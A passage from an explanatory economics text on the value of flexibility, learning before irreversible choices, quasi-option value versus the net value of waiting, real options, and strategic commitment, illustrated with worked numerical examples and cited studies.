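that is, if L is above about 56%. At t = 3, L must be above 91%, and at t = 10 only above 31%. So a distant and very uncertain goal can justify the junction even when the expedition will probably not find out where to go.

These figures leave out discounting, which makes no difference if every gain and loss comes at the end. But suppose the expedition loses the 5 points for the junction's extra supplies and danger at the start, and discounts the rescue by a factor of 0.95 per period. The junction is then the better choice only from t = 3 to t = 44. After that, the rescue is so far off that its present value is too small to make up for the loss.

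### Three conditions for the gain

Uncertainty makes a versatile position more valuable only if the agent learns something before it chooses, that information could change which option is best, and the agent is free to act on it.

A team that hears the news but can't move is no better off than the expedition without a radio, which never hears it. Suppose the storms that cause emergencies at sites 2 and 3 also close the paths to them half the time. At t = 5, the junction is then worth 80 × 0.727 + 40 × 0.273 − 5 ≈ 64.1, slightly less than the specialised camp. A switching cost has a milder effect. In the example with two equally good options and a spread of 10, an agent that has already prepared for one of them gains 5.6 from learning if switching is free and 2.0 if switching costs 10.

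News helps with a choice only if it can change how the options rank. Suppose a successful rescue will be worth either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and the value will be the same at every site. The expedition is now much less sure what it will achieve, but each camp is worth what it was before, because the average is still 100 and learning the value gives no reason to prefer one site to another.

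Options that rise and fall together contribute little for the same reason. Take two options that are each worth 0 or 100 with equal probability:

| How the two values are related | Chance that at least one is worth 100 | Gain from choosing after learning |
|---|---|---|
| They always match | 50% | 0 |
| They are independent | 75% | 25 |
| They are always opposite | 100% | 50 |

An agent that wants to be ready for a change should therefore look for options that do well in different circumstances from one another. In the bell-curve example, a correlation of 0.75 between the two options halves the gain.

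### Does better information favour the more flexible position?

The expedition either learned the right site or didn't, but most information is only partly reliable. Economists compare sources of information using an ordering that the mathematician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. As Epstein (1980) describes it in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, one source is more informative than another if every user would do at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever decision they face.

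Blackwell showed that this is the same as comparing how much each source will move the agent's beliefs. Suppose the expedition thinks sites 1 and 2 are equally likely. Without a scout, it will still put the chance of site 1 at 50% when it sets out. A scout who is right 80% of the time will move that figure to either 80% or 20%, and a perfect scout will move it to 100% or 0%. The average is 50% in every case, but a better scout moves the belief further from it. Economists call beliefs that will move further "more variable", a term that can be confusing because an agent with more variable beliefs expects to end up more certain.

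Many sources can't be ranked this way. If there are three possible sites, one scout might report only whether site 1 is the right one, and another only whether site 2 is. Each scout is more useful than the other for some decisions.

Jones and Ostroy connect this ordering to flexibility. Their principle is that the more variable an agent's beliefs will be, the more reason it has to choose the more flexible position, provided that information adds more value to that position than to the less flexible one. The two camps meet this condition because knowing the right site adds 80(1 − p) to the value of the junction but nothing to the value of the specialised camp, where the expedition can only go to site 1.

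In mathematical terms, let V(b) be the value of a position when the agent chooses its next action with belief b. The condition is that

V_flexible(b) − V_rigid(b)

is *convex* in b. A function is convex if its average over any two beliefs is at least as high as its value at the belief halfway between them. More variable beliefs raise the average of every convex function, so they raise the advantage of the flexible position. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that the condition is necessary as well. If the difference isn't convex, there is some starting belief and some source of information that adds more to the less flexible position. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, points out that this equivalence already appears in Jones and Ostroy's paper.

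None of this depends on the agent's attitude to risk. For any fixed action, expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it changes in a straight line as the probabilities change. When several actions are available, the position's value at each belief is the highest of these lines, and the highest of several straight lines is always convex. Jones and Ostroy apply their ideas to the demand for money. A risk-averse person may hold cash because its value is steady, but even someone indifferent to risk has a reason to hold it if she expects to learn soon what is worth buying.

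Whitmeyer finds that making an agent more risk-averse can raise or lower the value of information.

The condition can fail even when one position has every option that another has, plus one more. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor is treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break. At first she can only put the hand in a cast or leave it alone. An insurer then considers paying for one more treatment. This could be surgery, which is best only if she is confident that the break is displaced, or gentle exercises, a safe compromise that is never ideal but is acceptable for a wide range of beliefs about the injury.

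Suppose the hand is equally likely to be sprained or broken. The right treatment is worth 100, the wrong one is worth 0, and the exercises are worth 70 either way. These figures are not Whitmeyer's.

| | No test | Test that is right 60% of the time | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast or nothing | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Cast, nothing or exercises | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Advantage of the third treatment | 20 | 10 | 0 |

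Better information makes the option of exercises less valuable, because the exercises help the doctor cope with not knowing. If keeping them available means giving up 5 points, she should keep them when her test is poor but not when it is perfect. Better information makes the junction's paths to sites 2 and 3 more valuable, because the expedition can use them well only if it learns where to go.

Whitmeyer gives a precise test for whether adding a single option can reduce the value of information. It never does, whatever the information source and the starting belief, if the new option replaces only one existing option in the cases where the new one is now the best. Surgery passes this test, but the exercises fail because they replace both existing treatments when the doctor is unsure. Adding several options that each pass doesn't reduce the value of information either.

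De Lara gives the related example of a customer choosing a starter at an unfamiliar restaurant. If the menu changes so that she can have a starter or a dessert, but not both, learning about the restaurant may become more or less valuable to her. If she can have both, learning is always at least as valuable as before, because she can use what she learns in both choices. More generally, *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) states that information is more valuable in one decision problem than in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with their utilities added together.

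Whether better information favours a position therefore depends on what its extra options are for. As information improves, more options to act on news make the position a better choice, while safe compromises can make it a worse one.

### Learning before an irreversible action

Epstein studied how the prospect of learning changes what an agent does now. In his model, the agent acts, receives some information, acts again, and then discovers the truth. He kept the initial uncertainty the same and asked how the first action changes if the information received between the two actions is better by Blackwell's ordering.

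In the simplest case, the agent either takes an irreversible action now, which also settles its later choice, or leaves that choice open. Better information doesn't change the expected value of committing, because the agent can no longer act on it, but it can raise and never lowers the value of leaving the choice open. An agent that would leave the choice open with poor information will therefore also do so with better information. Epstein called this result trivial and included it mainly for comparison with cases in which the agent can partly commit.

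Epstein's example of partial commitment is a planner who divides land between farms and highways. The planner can pave more farmland later but can't turn a highway back into a farm. Epstein proves that the more the planner will learn before the second decision, the less the planner should pave now.

To see why, take the last acre the planner is thinking of leaving unpaved. Suppose that next period it will be worth 10 more as farmland than as highway if food is scarce, and 10 less if it isn't, with equal probability. Leaving it unpaved now gives him

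max(0, expected advantage of farmland)

next period, because he can still pave it if farmland looks like the worse use. If he learns nothing, the expected advantage is 0, so keeping the choice open is worth 0. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, the expected advantage is 6 after a forecast of scarcity and −6 otherwise. He keeps the farmland in the first case and paves it in the second, which is worth 3 on average. With a perfect forecast, the same acre is worth 5.

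A sharper forecast has this effect only if it helps the planner tell whether to pave more land at all. If two reports would both lead him to pave more, merging them into one vaguer report doesn't change how much he should pave now, though he may later pave the wrong amount.

The same reasoning applies to a producer who can order machines now for 8 each or later for 12 each. Each machine will be worth 20 in a boom and 0 in a slump, which are equally likely. If the producer learns nothing in the meantime, he should order now and expect a profit of 10 − 8 = 2 per machine. If he will learn whether there is a boom before the later order, he should wait. He then buys only in a boom, for an expected profit of 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 4 per machine. Epstein proves that better information never makes the first order larger in this model.

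### Epstein's convexity condition

Both results follow from a general theorem. Let J(x, b) be the most the agent can expect if its first decision was x and its belief after the information arrives is b. The first decision is now a quantity, such as the number of acres left unpaved. The theorem concerns the slope of J with respect to x, which is how much a little more x is worth for each belief:

- If the slope is convex in b, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.
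- If the slope is *concave* in b, meaning that its negative is convex, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x and others lower it.

The proof uses the fact that the average slope is zero at the best x, since otherwise the agent could do better by changing x slightly. If the slope is convex, better information raises its average above zero, so the agent gains from a little more x and the best x goes up. For the unpaved acre, the slope is convex because it is the larger of 0 and a straight line. For the machine, the slope is concave because it is the smaller of the later price and the machine's expected value.

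Epstein's condition is closely related to Jones and Ostroy's. If x measures how much flexibility the agent keeps, a convex slope means that each extra unit of flexibility makes information more valuable. Keeping more of something useful for the future doesn't always have this effect, as two of Epstein's examples show.

### Why learning can reduce saving

In the first of these examples, a person divides her wealth among spending in three periods. Saving more now gives her more choices later. She will learn something about the return on investment before deciding how much to save for the last period. Epstein shows that she may save less now if she will learn more, although it seems natural that she should save more.

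Better information lets her invest more when the return is high, which makes each unit of savings more productive and gives her a reason to save (the *substitution effect*). It also makes her future better for any given amount of savings, so she can afford to spend more now (the *income effect*).

In Epstein's model, the balance between them depends on α, her relative risk aversion. With a higher α, an extra unit of spending loses value more quickly as she becomes richer. Better information makes her save more in the first period if α is below 1 and less if α is above 1. If α is exactly 1, it doesn't change how much she saves.

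The following figures apply his formulas to an invented case. Savings keep their value from the first period to the second, then either quadruple or fall to a quarter, with equal probability. She doesn't discount later spending. The table shows the share of her wealth that she saves in the first period.

| Relative risk aversion | She learns nothing before her second decision | She learns the return |
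|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

This also shows where Jones and Ostroy's condition fails. Doubling the wealth she carries into the second period increases the utility she gains from learning the return by 41% if α is 0.5, but halves that gain if α is 2. Saving more gives her more freedom, but it also makes her richer, and when α is 2, a richer person gains less utility from learning the return.

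In this model α determines both her risk aversion and how willing she is to shift spending from one period to another. One of the journal's referees suggested to Epstein that this willingness, rather than risk aversion, explains the result.

### Why a firm may commit more when it expects to learn

Epstein's other exception is a firm that orders machines in the first period and hires workers in the second, then sells its output at a price it learns only at the end. If the firm expects better information about the price before it hires, it may order more or fewer machines.

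Suppose each machine needs one worker, whose wage is 5, and together they make one unit, which will sell for either 20 or 0 with equal probability. If the firm must hire before learning the selling price, a machine is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If it learns the price first, it hires only when the price is 20, so the machine is worth 0.5 × (20 − 5) = 7.5. If a machine costs 6, the firm buys only if it will learn the selling price before hiring. The purchase is irreversible, but the firm needs the machine to act on what it learns.

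Suppose a machine or a worker can do the job alone, and there is one unit to make. A machine costs 6 now and a worker costs 7 later. If the firm learns nothing, the machine is better, with an expected profit of 4 against 3. If the firm learns the price before hiring, its expected profit from using a worker is 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so it shouldn't buy the machine.

Whether earlier information increases or reduces the order for machines therefore depends on whether machines and workers complement or replace each other. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily the firm can replace one input with the other. Epstein gives a threshold for a standard family of production functions when the firm learns the exact price before hiring. If doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^μ, with μ below 1, earlier information reduces the order when the elasticity is above 1/(1 − μ) and increases it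 when the elasticity is below that. With μ at 0.5, the threshold is 2.

### How general is the effect?

Better information tends to favour actions that are less irreversible, which economists call the *irreversibility effect*. Arrow and Fisher established it in 1974, as did Henry separately. *Option Value and Flexibility* explains that their result applies when total utility is the sum of the utilities of the first and second decisions, a limitation that Epstein emphasised. The planner's problem has this form, but the saver's doesn't, because how much she can spend in the second period depends on both of her decisions.

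Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including in some problems where the utilities don't simply add up. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a working-paper version, agrees that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, as Epstein's saver is when α is high. It also finds that the effect holds whenever the value of information rises with flexibility, which is Jones and Ostroy's condition. The disagreement is mainly about how often real problems meet that condition.

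Expecting to learn more is also different from being less uncertain at the start, although both leave the agent better informed when it chooses. Suppose the expedition is choosing a camp for five periods ahead. If it becomes 90% sure now that site 1 will be the right one, the specialised camp's value rises from 65.4 to 81, which is higher than the junction's. If its beliefs stay the same but it becomes sure that it will learn which site is right before setting out, the junction is worth 75 and the specialised camp is still worth 65.4. Epstein likewise found no general relation between the effects of the two changes on the first decision.

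Epstein assumed that information arrives over time whatever the agent does, but sometimes the agent has to act to learn. A mining company may be able to find out whether a district contains ore only by sinking a shaft, which it can't undo. If the company waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing, so the prospect of learning can be a reason to dig. *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* gives a general condition for comparing first decisions that also covers cases where the agent's actions affect what it learns.

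## How much is it worth paying to keep an option open?

Keeping an option open usually costs something. A firm that waits for news about prices gives up the income it could have earned in the meantime, and a landowner who leaves a forest standing does without the crops. Economists have two standard measures of what the agent gets in return:

- *Quasi-option value* is what the agent gains from learning, given that it waits.
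- The *net value of waiting* is how much more the agent can expect if it is able to wait and learn than if it has to act now or never.

Quasi-option value goes back to the 1974 papers in which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, established the irreversibility effect. The net value of waiting comes from research on business investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Both measures are often called "option value", although they can give different numbers for the same decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a book on cost-benefit analysis, warns that some environmental economists also use "option value" for an adjustment that arises from risk aversion and can be negative. Quasi-option value and the net value of waiting are never negative, and neither requires the agent to be risk-averse.

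### Two answers for one factory

In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a firm can build a factory for 1,600 but can't get the money back. The factory makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year on, the price will stay at either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%, so money received next year is worth 1/1.1 as much as money today, and an income of 200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today.

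*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works out what three plans are worth:

| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 | 600 |
| Decide now to build next year, whatever the price | (200 + 2,000 − 1,600)/1.1 | 545 |
| Wait, and build only if the price is 300 | 0.5 × (300 + 3,000 − 1,600)/1.1 | 773 |

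Quasi-option value is the difference in value between the two plans that involve waiting, 773 − 545, which is 227 when calculated from unrounded figures. The net value of waiting is the difference in value between waiting for news and building now, 773 − 600 = 173.

The 227 is what the firm gains by using the news to avoid a loss. If the price falls to 100, a factory built next year costs 1,600 and brings in only 1,100, a loss of 500. This loss has a 50% chance of happening and would come a year from now, so avoiding it is worth 0.5 × 500/1.1 = 227 today.

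Delay itself has a cost, which lowers the net value of waiting. The firm loses this year's income of 200 and saves about 145 by spending the 1,600 a year later, so a year's delay costs it about 55 if it learns nothing. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate split the net value of waiting into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself.

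How much the firm should pay depends on what it is buying. If its building permit runs out today, it should pay up to 173 to extend the permit by a year. If the builders can't start until next year but want a binding order today, it should pay up to 227 for the right to cancel the order once it knows the price. If it has no permit, it should pay up to 773 for one that is valid in both years. If it already has such a permit and a perfect forecaster offers to tell it next year's price today, it should pay at most 27, because it can wait a year and learn the price for free.

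### From a measure to a decision

A planner who knows only the quasi-option value can easily make the wrong choice. Here the firm should wait, because waiting is worth 773 and building now is worth 600. Yet subtracting 227 from 600 for the lost chance to learn leaves 373, a positive number that seems to favour building. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the planner must also count what waiting would be worth without any news, which is 545 here. The firm should build now only if building is worth more than 227 + 545.

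The agent should wait if the net value of waiting is positive. When it is zero, the agent should act now if acting is profitable and otherwise drop the project. Traeger finds this measure more straightforward for making the decision, but quasi-option value more useful for showing how much of the benefit comes from learning.

The two measures move apart and together as the cost of the factory changes:

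| Cost of factory | Build now | Wait, no news | Wait for news | Quasi-option value | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 909 | 955 | 45 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 600 | 545 | 773 | 227 | 173 |
| 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,400 | −200 | 0 (never build) | 409 | 409 | 409 |

When the factory costs 1,200, the quasi-option value is positive but the firm should build at once. Waiting for news would let it avoid a small loss if the price fell, but that benefit is smaller than the cost of delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused an earlier critic of confusing a positive quasi-option value with a sufficient reason to wait. They argued that quasi-option value always strengthens the case for waiting, but that the case for acting now can still be stronger.

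Both measures are highest at a cost of 2,200, where a firm without news would just break even. At lower costs the firm would build without news, so news helps only by stopping it when the price falls. At higher costs it would not build, so news helps only by leading it to build when the price rises. The 2015 paper shows that quasi-option value is the smaller of these two benefits. An agent that is already nearly sure what to do therefore has little to gain from waiting to learn.

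*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) shows that the two measures are equal if an agent that expected no news would not act now and would gain nothing by acting later. In the table, the factories that cost 2,200 or more meet this condition, but the original one does not. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the measures are equivalent, but his proof in effect subtracted the value of waiting without news for both measures, whereas Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with acting now or never.

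The 773 value of waiting already includes everything the firm gains from learning, so adding either measure would count the same benefit twice, like the cleaning robot's bonus. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages. Using averages here makes waiting look worth 545 instead of 773.

### Pricing the opportunity like a financial option

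The firm's opportunity resembles a *call option*, a contract that gives an investor the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists therefore call such opportunities *real options* and can sometimes price them with methods from finance.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, makes the same calculation for a factory half the size. The factory costs 800, and the price of a widget will go from 100 to either 150 or 50. Building now is worth 300, and waiting to see the new price is worth 386. To value the opportunity to build without averaging over the outcomes, he imagines an investor who buys that opportunity and also borrows and sells 8.5 widgets, which she must buy back next year.

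Next year the opportunity will be worth 850 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Buying back the widgets will cost 8.5 × 150 = 1,275 or 8.5 × 50 = 425. The investor therefore ends up with −425 either way, so she bears no risk and should earn exactly the interest rate. If F is the price of the opportunity today, she starts with F − 850. She also has to pay the lender of the widgets 10 each, or 85 in all. So

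−425 − 85 = 1.1 × (F − 850)

which gives F = 386, the same as before. The method needs an asset whose price moves with the price of widgets. If there is none, the firm has to go back to comparing the average value of each plan.

Pindyck treats the lost option as part of the cost of building. The full cost is then the 800 spent on the factory plus the 386 that waiting is worth, or 1,186. This is more than the 1,100 the factory is worth, so the firm should wait. He also considers a firm that builds now and sells its widgets in advance at next year's expected price. This removes the risk, but building now is still worth 300 and waiting 386. The firm should still wait, because it may learn that the factory isn't worth building.

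### Why only bad news matters for timing

Suppose next year's price in the original example will be 350 or 50 instead of 300 or 100. The average is the same, so building now is still worth 600. Waiting for news is now worth 0.5 × (350 + 3,500 − 1,600)/1.1 = 1,023, so the net value of waiting rises from 173 to 423. It seems as if the better upside and the worse downside must both contribute. Changing one price at a time shows that they don't:

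| Next year's price | Build now | Wait for news | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| 350 or 100 | 850 | 1,023 | 173 |
| 300 or 50 | 350 | 773 | 423 |
| 350 or 50 | 600 | 1,023 | 423 |

Raising the high price from 300 to 350 adds 250 to the value of both plans, because the firm will own a factory in that case whether it builds now or waits. Lowering the low price from 100 to 50 takes 250 off the value of building now but doesn't change the value of waiting, because a firm that waits won't build if the price falls. With the probabilities fixed, the choice between acting now and waiting depends on how bad the bad outcomes are, not on how good the good ones are. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the *bad news principle* in 1983.

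The probabilities still matter. In the original example, the firm should build at once if the chance of a fall in price is below 12%, because the loss it might avoid is too unlikely to justify a year's delay. The principle also applies only to the decision of when to build. A higher upside makes the permit more valuable, so a firm deciding how much to bid for it should also consider the good outcomes.

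Pindyck suggests that governments wanting firms to invest may achieve more with stable and credible policies than with tax incentives or lower interest rates. The factory example shows how this could happen. Waiting is better by 173, so a subsidy of 100 for building this year would not persuade the firm to build now. A guarantee that the price will never fall below 150 would, because a factory built next year would then bring in at least 1,650 and the firm could no longer regret building it. But the example leaves out the cost of the guarantee to the government, which would have to pay whenever the price fell below 150.

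### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Quasi-option value measures what information is worth to an agent that has already decided to wait. The overall value of information measures what it is worth to an agent that can still choose whether to wait, based on what it expects to learn. If the firm expects to learn the price, it should wait, which is worth 773. If it expects to learn nothing, it should build now, which is worth 600. The overall value of information is therefore 173, compared with a quasi-option value of 227.

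*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value is bounded by the overall value of information, and *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) explains that this bound is a minimum. If the agent should wait whether or not it expects news, the two values are equal. If it should act now in both cases, information is worth nothing overall, but quasi-option value may still be positive, as it is for the factory that costs 1,200. If the agent should wait only when it expects news, quasi-option value is higher because it is measured against a worse alternative, worth 545 instead of 600.

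The 2015 paper claims that Hanemann was wrong, citing projects that are likely to become more profitable later, but its objection works only if one equates the value of information with the net value of waiting. That assumes the firm would otherwise have to act now or never. Suppose a widget sells for only 50 this year, with everything else in the original example unchanged. Building now is then worth 450 and waiting for news is still worth 773, so the net value of waiting is 323, well above the quasi-option value of 227. But a firm that expects no news can still build next year, which is worth 545, so information adds only 227 (773 − 545, before rounding) and Hanemann's bound holds.

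Fisher and Hanemann apply their measure to a mountainous part of Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to develop a cheaper kind of corn, but only if nobody clears the land. Many of the figures are assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann give preservation a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and development a 90% chance, up to $7 billion. The average future benefit is $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development.

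Even so, the quasi-option value of preserving the land is $0.328 billion, because the corn might turn out to be worth more than the development. A planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. If the planner used only the averages, any excess would be enough.

Fisher and Hanemann prove their results for choices between developing everything and developing nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when the agent can choose how much to develop. The following example, which is not his, shows how the bound can fail. A landowner can clear none, half or all of a forest, and can clear more next year but can't replant. Clearing half or all of it now brings in 10 at once. Next year's value depends on whether visitors or farmers turn out to want the land, which are equally likely:

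| State of the forest next year | Visitors want it | Farmers want it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Half cleared | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Fully cleared | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If the owner will learn nothing, she should leave the forest intact, which is worth 70. If she will learn who wants it before she makes her final choice, waiting is worth 100, so the quasi-option value is 100 − 70 = 30. But clearing half now is worth 110, because she gets 10 at once and can still reach the right state in either case. The information is therefore worth 110 − 70 = 40, which is more than the quasi-option value, and the prospect of learning makes her clear more now. The intact forest is a safe compromise, like the exercises for the injured hand, and she no longer needs it if she will learn who wants the forest.

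### When waiting is also irreversible

A firm that delays building a factory can build the same one next year, but in climate policy, waiting can also do permanent harm. A government that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. But if it waits and warming turns out to be severe, it may be unable to undo the damage from the emissions in the meantime. The OECD chapter points out that anyone arguing for waiting until the science improves has to allow for both risks.

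Suppose that cutting emissions costs 100 and that severe and mild warming are equally likely. Cutting now would prevent damage worth 300 if warming is severe and 20 if it is mild. If the government waits to find out, and warming is severe, later cuts will come too late to prevent damage worth d. Leaving out interest, the two plans are worth

cut now: 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 20 − 100 = 60

wait, and cut only if warming is severe: 0.5 × (300 − d − 100) = 100 − d/2

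The government should wait only if d is below 80. That is also the amount it would waste by cutting emissions if warming is mild, since it would spend 100 to prevent damage of 20. If p is the probability of severe warming, waiting is better when

p · d < (1 − p) · 80

With p at 80%, for example, the government should wait only if the delay would cause less than 20 in permanent damage.

Quasi-option value doesn't reflect this conflict. With equal probabilities, it is 40 whether d is 0 or 100. Its calculation assumes that the government waits, so the damage from waiting appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The net value of waiting is 40 − d/2 as long as that is positive, so it falls to zero when d reaches 80.

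How much each irreversibility matters depends on what it would cost to undo. If the government could sell the equipment for 50, it would lose only 50 by cutting emissions needlessly, and waiting would be better only if d were below 50. If it could instead reverse the damage from delay for 40, for instance by removing carbon dioxide from the air, d could never effectively exceed 40, and the government should wait.

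These calculations need probabilities, and the OECD chapter notes that nobody has reliable ones for the worst climate outcomes. Waiting may provide better estimates, but the government has to decide without them whether to wait.

### When uncertainty does not delay investment

Caballero shows in *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (1991) that irreversibility alone isn't enough to make firms invest less when the future is more uncertain, so the factory example doesn't generalize to every firm.

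He builds on earlier work by Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel, who found that uncertain prices can encourage investment. A firm can hire more workers when prices are high and fewer when they are low, so it gains more from a high price than it loses from a low one. Suppose a machine earns a profit equal to the square of the price. At a steady price of 10, it earns 100. If the price is equally likely to be 5 or 15, it earns (25 + 225)/2 = 125 on average. If the machine costs 110 and has no resale value, it is worth buying only when the price is uncertain.

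Caballero finds that this still holds when investment is irreversible, as long as the firm can sell as much as it likes at the market price and doubling its inputs doubles its output. Under those conditions, buying a machine now doesn't make another machine less useful later. Dixit and Pindyck's firm can build only one factory. If it could build one now and another next year without either affecting the other's profits, it would gain 600 from the first and 773 from the option to build the second. It would have no reason to wait, because building now would no longer prevent it from building next year.

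Most firms can't keep selling more without lowering their price, so each machine a firm buys reduces the profit from the next one, and after bad news it may be stuck with too many. Caballero calculated how uncertainty affects investment by a firm that loses 2.5% of its sales if it raises its price by 1%. Uncertainty had little effect when reducing the firm's stock of machines was no more expensive than adding to it. It lowered investment more as reducing the stock became more expensive, up to 50 times as expensive as adding to it.

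Caballero's competitive case also assumes that the firm faces the same spread of prices whatever its rivals do. He acknowledges that Pindyck made compelling arguments against this assumption when competition is perfect and investment can't be reversed at all. If the price rises, new firms enter and bring it down, but if it falls, the existing firms can't leave. Each firm then bears the full effect of bad news and gets only part of the benefit of good news, which gives it a reason to be cautious after all.

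Uncertainty can also encourage investment when the firm has to start a project to learn about it, like the mining company that must sink a shaft to look for ore. In a later paper, Pindyck distinguishes two reasons a project's cost may be uncertain, using nuclear power plants in the 1980s as an example. The prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm builds, so it can wait and watch them. But it can find out how difficult the project is only by working on it.

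Suppose a plant will be worth 700 when finished. The first stage costs 100 and shows whether the rest will cost 400 or 1,200, which are equally likely. The firm should start even though the average total cost of finishing the plant is 900, because it can stop if the rest turns out to cost 1,200. Its expected profit is then 0.5 × (700 − 400) − 100 = 50. If the rest were certain to cost the average of 800, starting would not be worthwhile.

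Fisher and Hanemann accept this point but argue that environmental uncertainty is usually different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing it. Even when development is the only way to learn, a small amount of it may be enough.

### Do people pay what the theory recommends?

The evidence on this is thin, and much of it comes from surveys. The OECD chapter describes a 2008 study by Corrigan and colleagues, who asked 158 people about improving the water quality of Clear Lake in Iowa. Some of the questions let people delay the decision for a year and learn more about what the improvements would be worth to them. The researchers estimated that this chance to learn was worth more than 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvements. In a 2010 study by Strazzera and colleagues, residents of a Sardinian city valued cautious plans for a nearby wetland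 more highly when they heard that there was more to learn about it.

These answers go in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show that people value waiting correctly. The questions were hypothetical, and some respondents may have preferred delay because they disliked committing themselves. The surveys also don't show what firms or governments do when real money is at stake.

Estimates for actual land-use decisions are rarer. Bulte and colleagues (2002), also cited in the OECD chapter, calculated quasi-option value for tropical forests in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered much less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries and how fast forests will gain value as they become scarcer.

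## When is an agent better off with fewer options?

A landowner may give up too much income to keep a forest standing, but having the choice doesn't itself harm her. If keeping the choice open were free, she could ignore it. Kreps's axiom that a longer menu is never worse expresses the same idea. This assumes that other agents don't react to the options an agent has, that the agent will later choose as it would now want to, and that it loses nothing by ignoring an option. If any of these assumptions is false, the agent may be better off with fewer options.

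### When other agents respond

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that one side in a conflict can gain by visibly giving up some of its options, because the opponent's choice depends on what it expects that side to do. A standard illustration is the *entry game*. An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and another firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to join. If the entrant joins, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

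| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent accommodates | 5 | 5 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | −1 | 2 |

If the entrant comes in, the incumbent gets 5 by accommodating and only 2 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can work this out in advance, so even if the incumbent threatens a price war, the entrant has no reason to believe it. The entrant comes in, and the incumbent ends with 5.

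Now suppose the incumbent has given up the option of accommodating. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent gets 10. The incumbent has gained 5 by giving up its better response to entry. If the entrant were going to enter regardless, the old rule would still hold, and the option to accommodate would be worth 3 to the incumbent.

The entrant has to know about the commitment before it decides, and it has to believe that the incumbent can't go back on it. If the entrant thinks there is a chance r that the incumbent can still accommodate, it expects

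5r − (1 − r) = 6r − 1

from coming in, so it will come in if r is above one in six. The incumbent also takes a risk, because an entrant that misses the news or doubts it will start a price war that the incumbent can't avoid. With a chance q of this, committing is worth 10 − 8q on average, which is better than 5 only if q is below 62.5%.

The incumbent would do best if it kept the option to accommodate but the entrant believed that the incumbent had to fight. So the option hurts the incumbent only because the entrant believes the incumbent has it. But a sensible entrant knows that the incumbent would like to bluff, and will want proof that the option is gone.

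Few firms can make it impossible for themselves to share a market, but they can make sharing unattractive. The teaching slides *Strategic Pre-Commitment* (Munoz-Garcia, 2017) describe an incumbent that makes entry unprofitable by investing heavily in capacity before the entrant decides. Suppose, in the game above, that the extra capacity costs 4 and earns this back only in a price war. The incumbent then gets 6 if the entrant stays out, 1 if it accommodates and 2 if it fights. Because it would now rather fight than accommodate, the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 6. This works only if the capacity costs more than 3, so that the incumbent prefers fighting to accommodating, and less than 5, so that keeping the entrant out is more profitable than sharing the market without the extra capacity.

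### When demand is uncertain

In the entry game, the incumbent knows what the market will be worth. A firm that commits before it knows the demand for its product may make too much or too little. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, compared the advantage of moving first with the value of staying flexible. They found that with linear demand and costs, flexibility can be worth more.

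An agent can be better off with fewer options when committing to one changes what a rival does. In an example with invented figures, two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 22 minus the total number of units they make. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits to making 6 units before its rival chooses, the rival does best by making only 3, and the first firm earns 18.

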